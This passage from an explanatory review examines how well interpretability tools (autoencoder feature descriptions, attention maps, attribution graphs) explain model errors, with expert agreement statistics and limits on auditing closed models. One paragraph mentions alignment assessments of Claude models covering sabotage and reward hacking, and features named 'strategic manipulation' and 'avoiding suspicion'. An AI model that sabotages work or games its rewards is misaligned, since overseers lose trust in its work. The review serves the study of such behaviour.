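| Judgment | Share of features, across the three experts |
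|---|---|
| The descriptions fit | 45–51% |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| The descriptions miss a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4–7.2% |
| The descriptions miss a topic or context | 1.5–4.5% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

The problem was usually the feature itself, so a better description wouldn't have helped. In an audit, a neat label would make such a feature seem meaningful when it isn't.

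The last category is rare. In one example, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description looked accurate on its own, and an expert found the problem only by comparing the two features. Similarly, a visual "dog" feature could be inactive on a picture of a dog because another feature covers that kind of dog. An auditor who saw only the first feature might wrongly conclude that the encoder had missed the dog.

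Kim and colleagues evaluated the labels against a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. A language model and one of the researchers each labelled these features again, and the researcher made the final decision. They scored the labels with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category, then averages the results so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

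| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, labels made by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, the classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The automatic scores were too high. Automatic scoring identified only 10% of the features without a coherent pattern and rated 58% of them well explained. Individual experts identified 67–87%, but they also rejected more of the good descriptions.

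The combined score of 0.62 can't be extended to all 16,384 features, because every feature in the reference set had a label from at least one of the three experts. The estimate that about half the descriptions fit is also rough, because it relies mostly on the classifier's labels. Those labels may be better on typical features than on the reference set, which contains many ambiguous features that the tool had selected for inspection. The reference labels reflect one researcher's understanding of the categories, as acknowledged in the paper.

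It is unclear how far these proportions apply to visual features. There is little reason to expect better results for those, because the automated descriptions of LLaVA's image neurons hardly outperformed descriptions based on random pictures.

### How people read the explanations

In most of these tools, a person makes the final judgment about what a map or graph means. Tan and colleagues had two annotators judge independently whether each failure was visible in the heat map, visible only in the graph, or unexplained. Before discussing their criteria, the annotators agreed on 71% of the cases from IFEval, 50% from MATH and 47% from EvalPlus. If the three outcomes were equally common, random labels would match a third of the time.

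The annotators agreed even less on what had gone wrong in IFEval's explained failures. They had to decide whether the model gave too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both, and they agreed in only 7 of 18 cases. After discussion, agreement on EvalPlus cases reached 88% for whether a failure was explained and 83% for the type of failure. Clear criteria therefore help a great deal, but an auditor working alone on one answer has nobody to compare judgments with.

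Seeing a suggested explanation first can also bias the reader. One of the *DECODE* experts read the automated descriptions before the texts that activated a feature. For one feature, the description was the word "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. Later, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, as happened with two other features. The other two experts formed their own hypothesis first and showed no such effect. This is only one person's behaviour, but looking at the evidence before the explanation is an easy way to avoid the risk.

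Neither study measured whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. An experiment could test this by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers, giving explanations to only some participants, and recording how often each group accepts each kind of answer. If explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and of wrong answers from 30% to 45% (invented numbers), people would trust the model more but be no better at telling when it is wrong. Attention maps could well have this effect, because a map centred on the right object looks reassuring but, in the models that Mann and colleagues tested, had no relation to whether the answer was correct.

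### Auditing closed models

Most of these tools need a model's weights and activations, so only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can run them on a closed commercial model. Developers use some of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

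Those experiments were part of an alignment assessment that covered behaviour such as sabotage and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The analysis of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a similar focus. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists features including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These results show that autoencoders can be applied to a frontier model, but they provide little evidence about whether autoencoders would explain why a model misread a photograph.

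Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) comes closer to vision with a note on visual features in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and SVG (code for drawings). The company describes the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. Drawings entered as text also bypass the vision encoder, so studying them can't reveal errors that arise there.

Outsiders could audit a similar open model instead, but its errors may have different causes or may not occur in the closed model. The probe that worked well on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL was much weaker on PaliGemma. Errors can also depend on model size. When Tan and colleagues gave larger Qwen3 models the IFEval cases that the smallest one had failed, most of the wrong preferences disappeared. For most of these errors, an explanation drawn from the smallest model would therefore not apply to the larger ones.

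Users who can send images to a closed model can still test it from outside by recolouring the lamp, blanking out the picture or asking the same question ten times. In the three open models, agreement among ten samples predicted correctness with a ROC-AUC of about 0.8, and 90.8% of answers were correct when all ten samples agreed. Image edits can show which evidence an answer depends on, but not where inside the model that evidence was lost. EAGLE also needs no internal activations, but it needs the probability of a chosen token after a fixed beginning, which a commercial interface may not provide.
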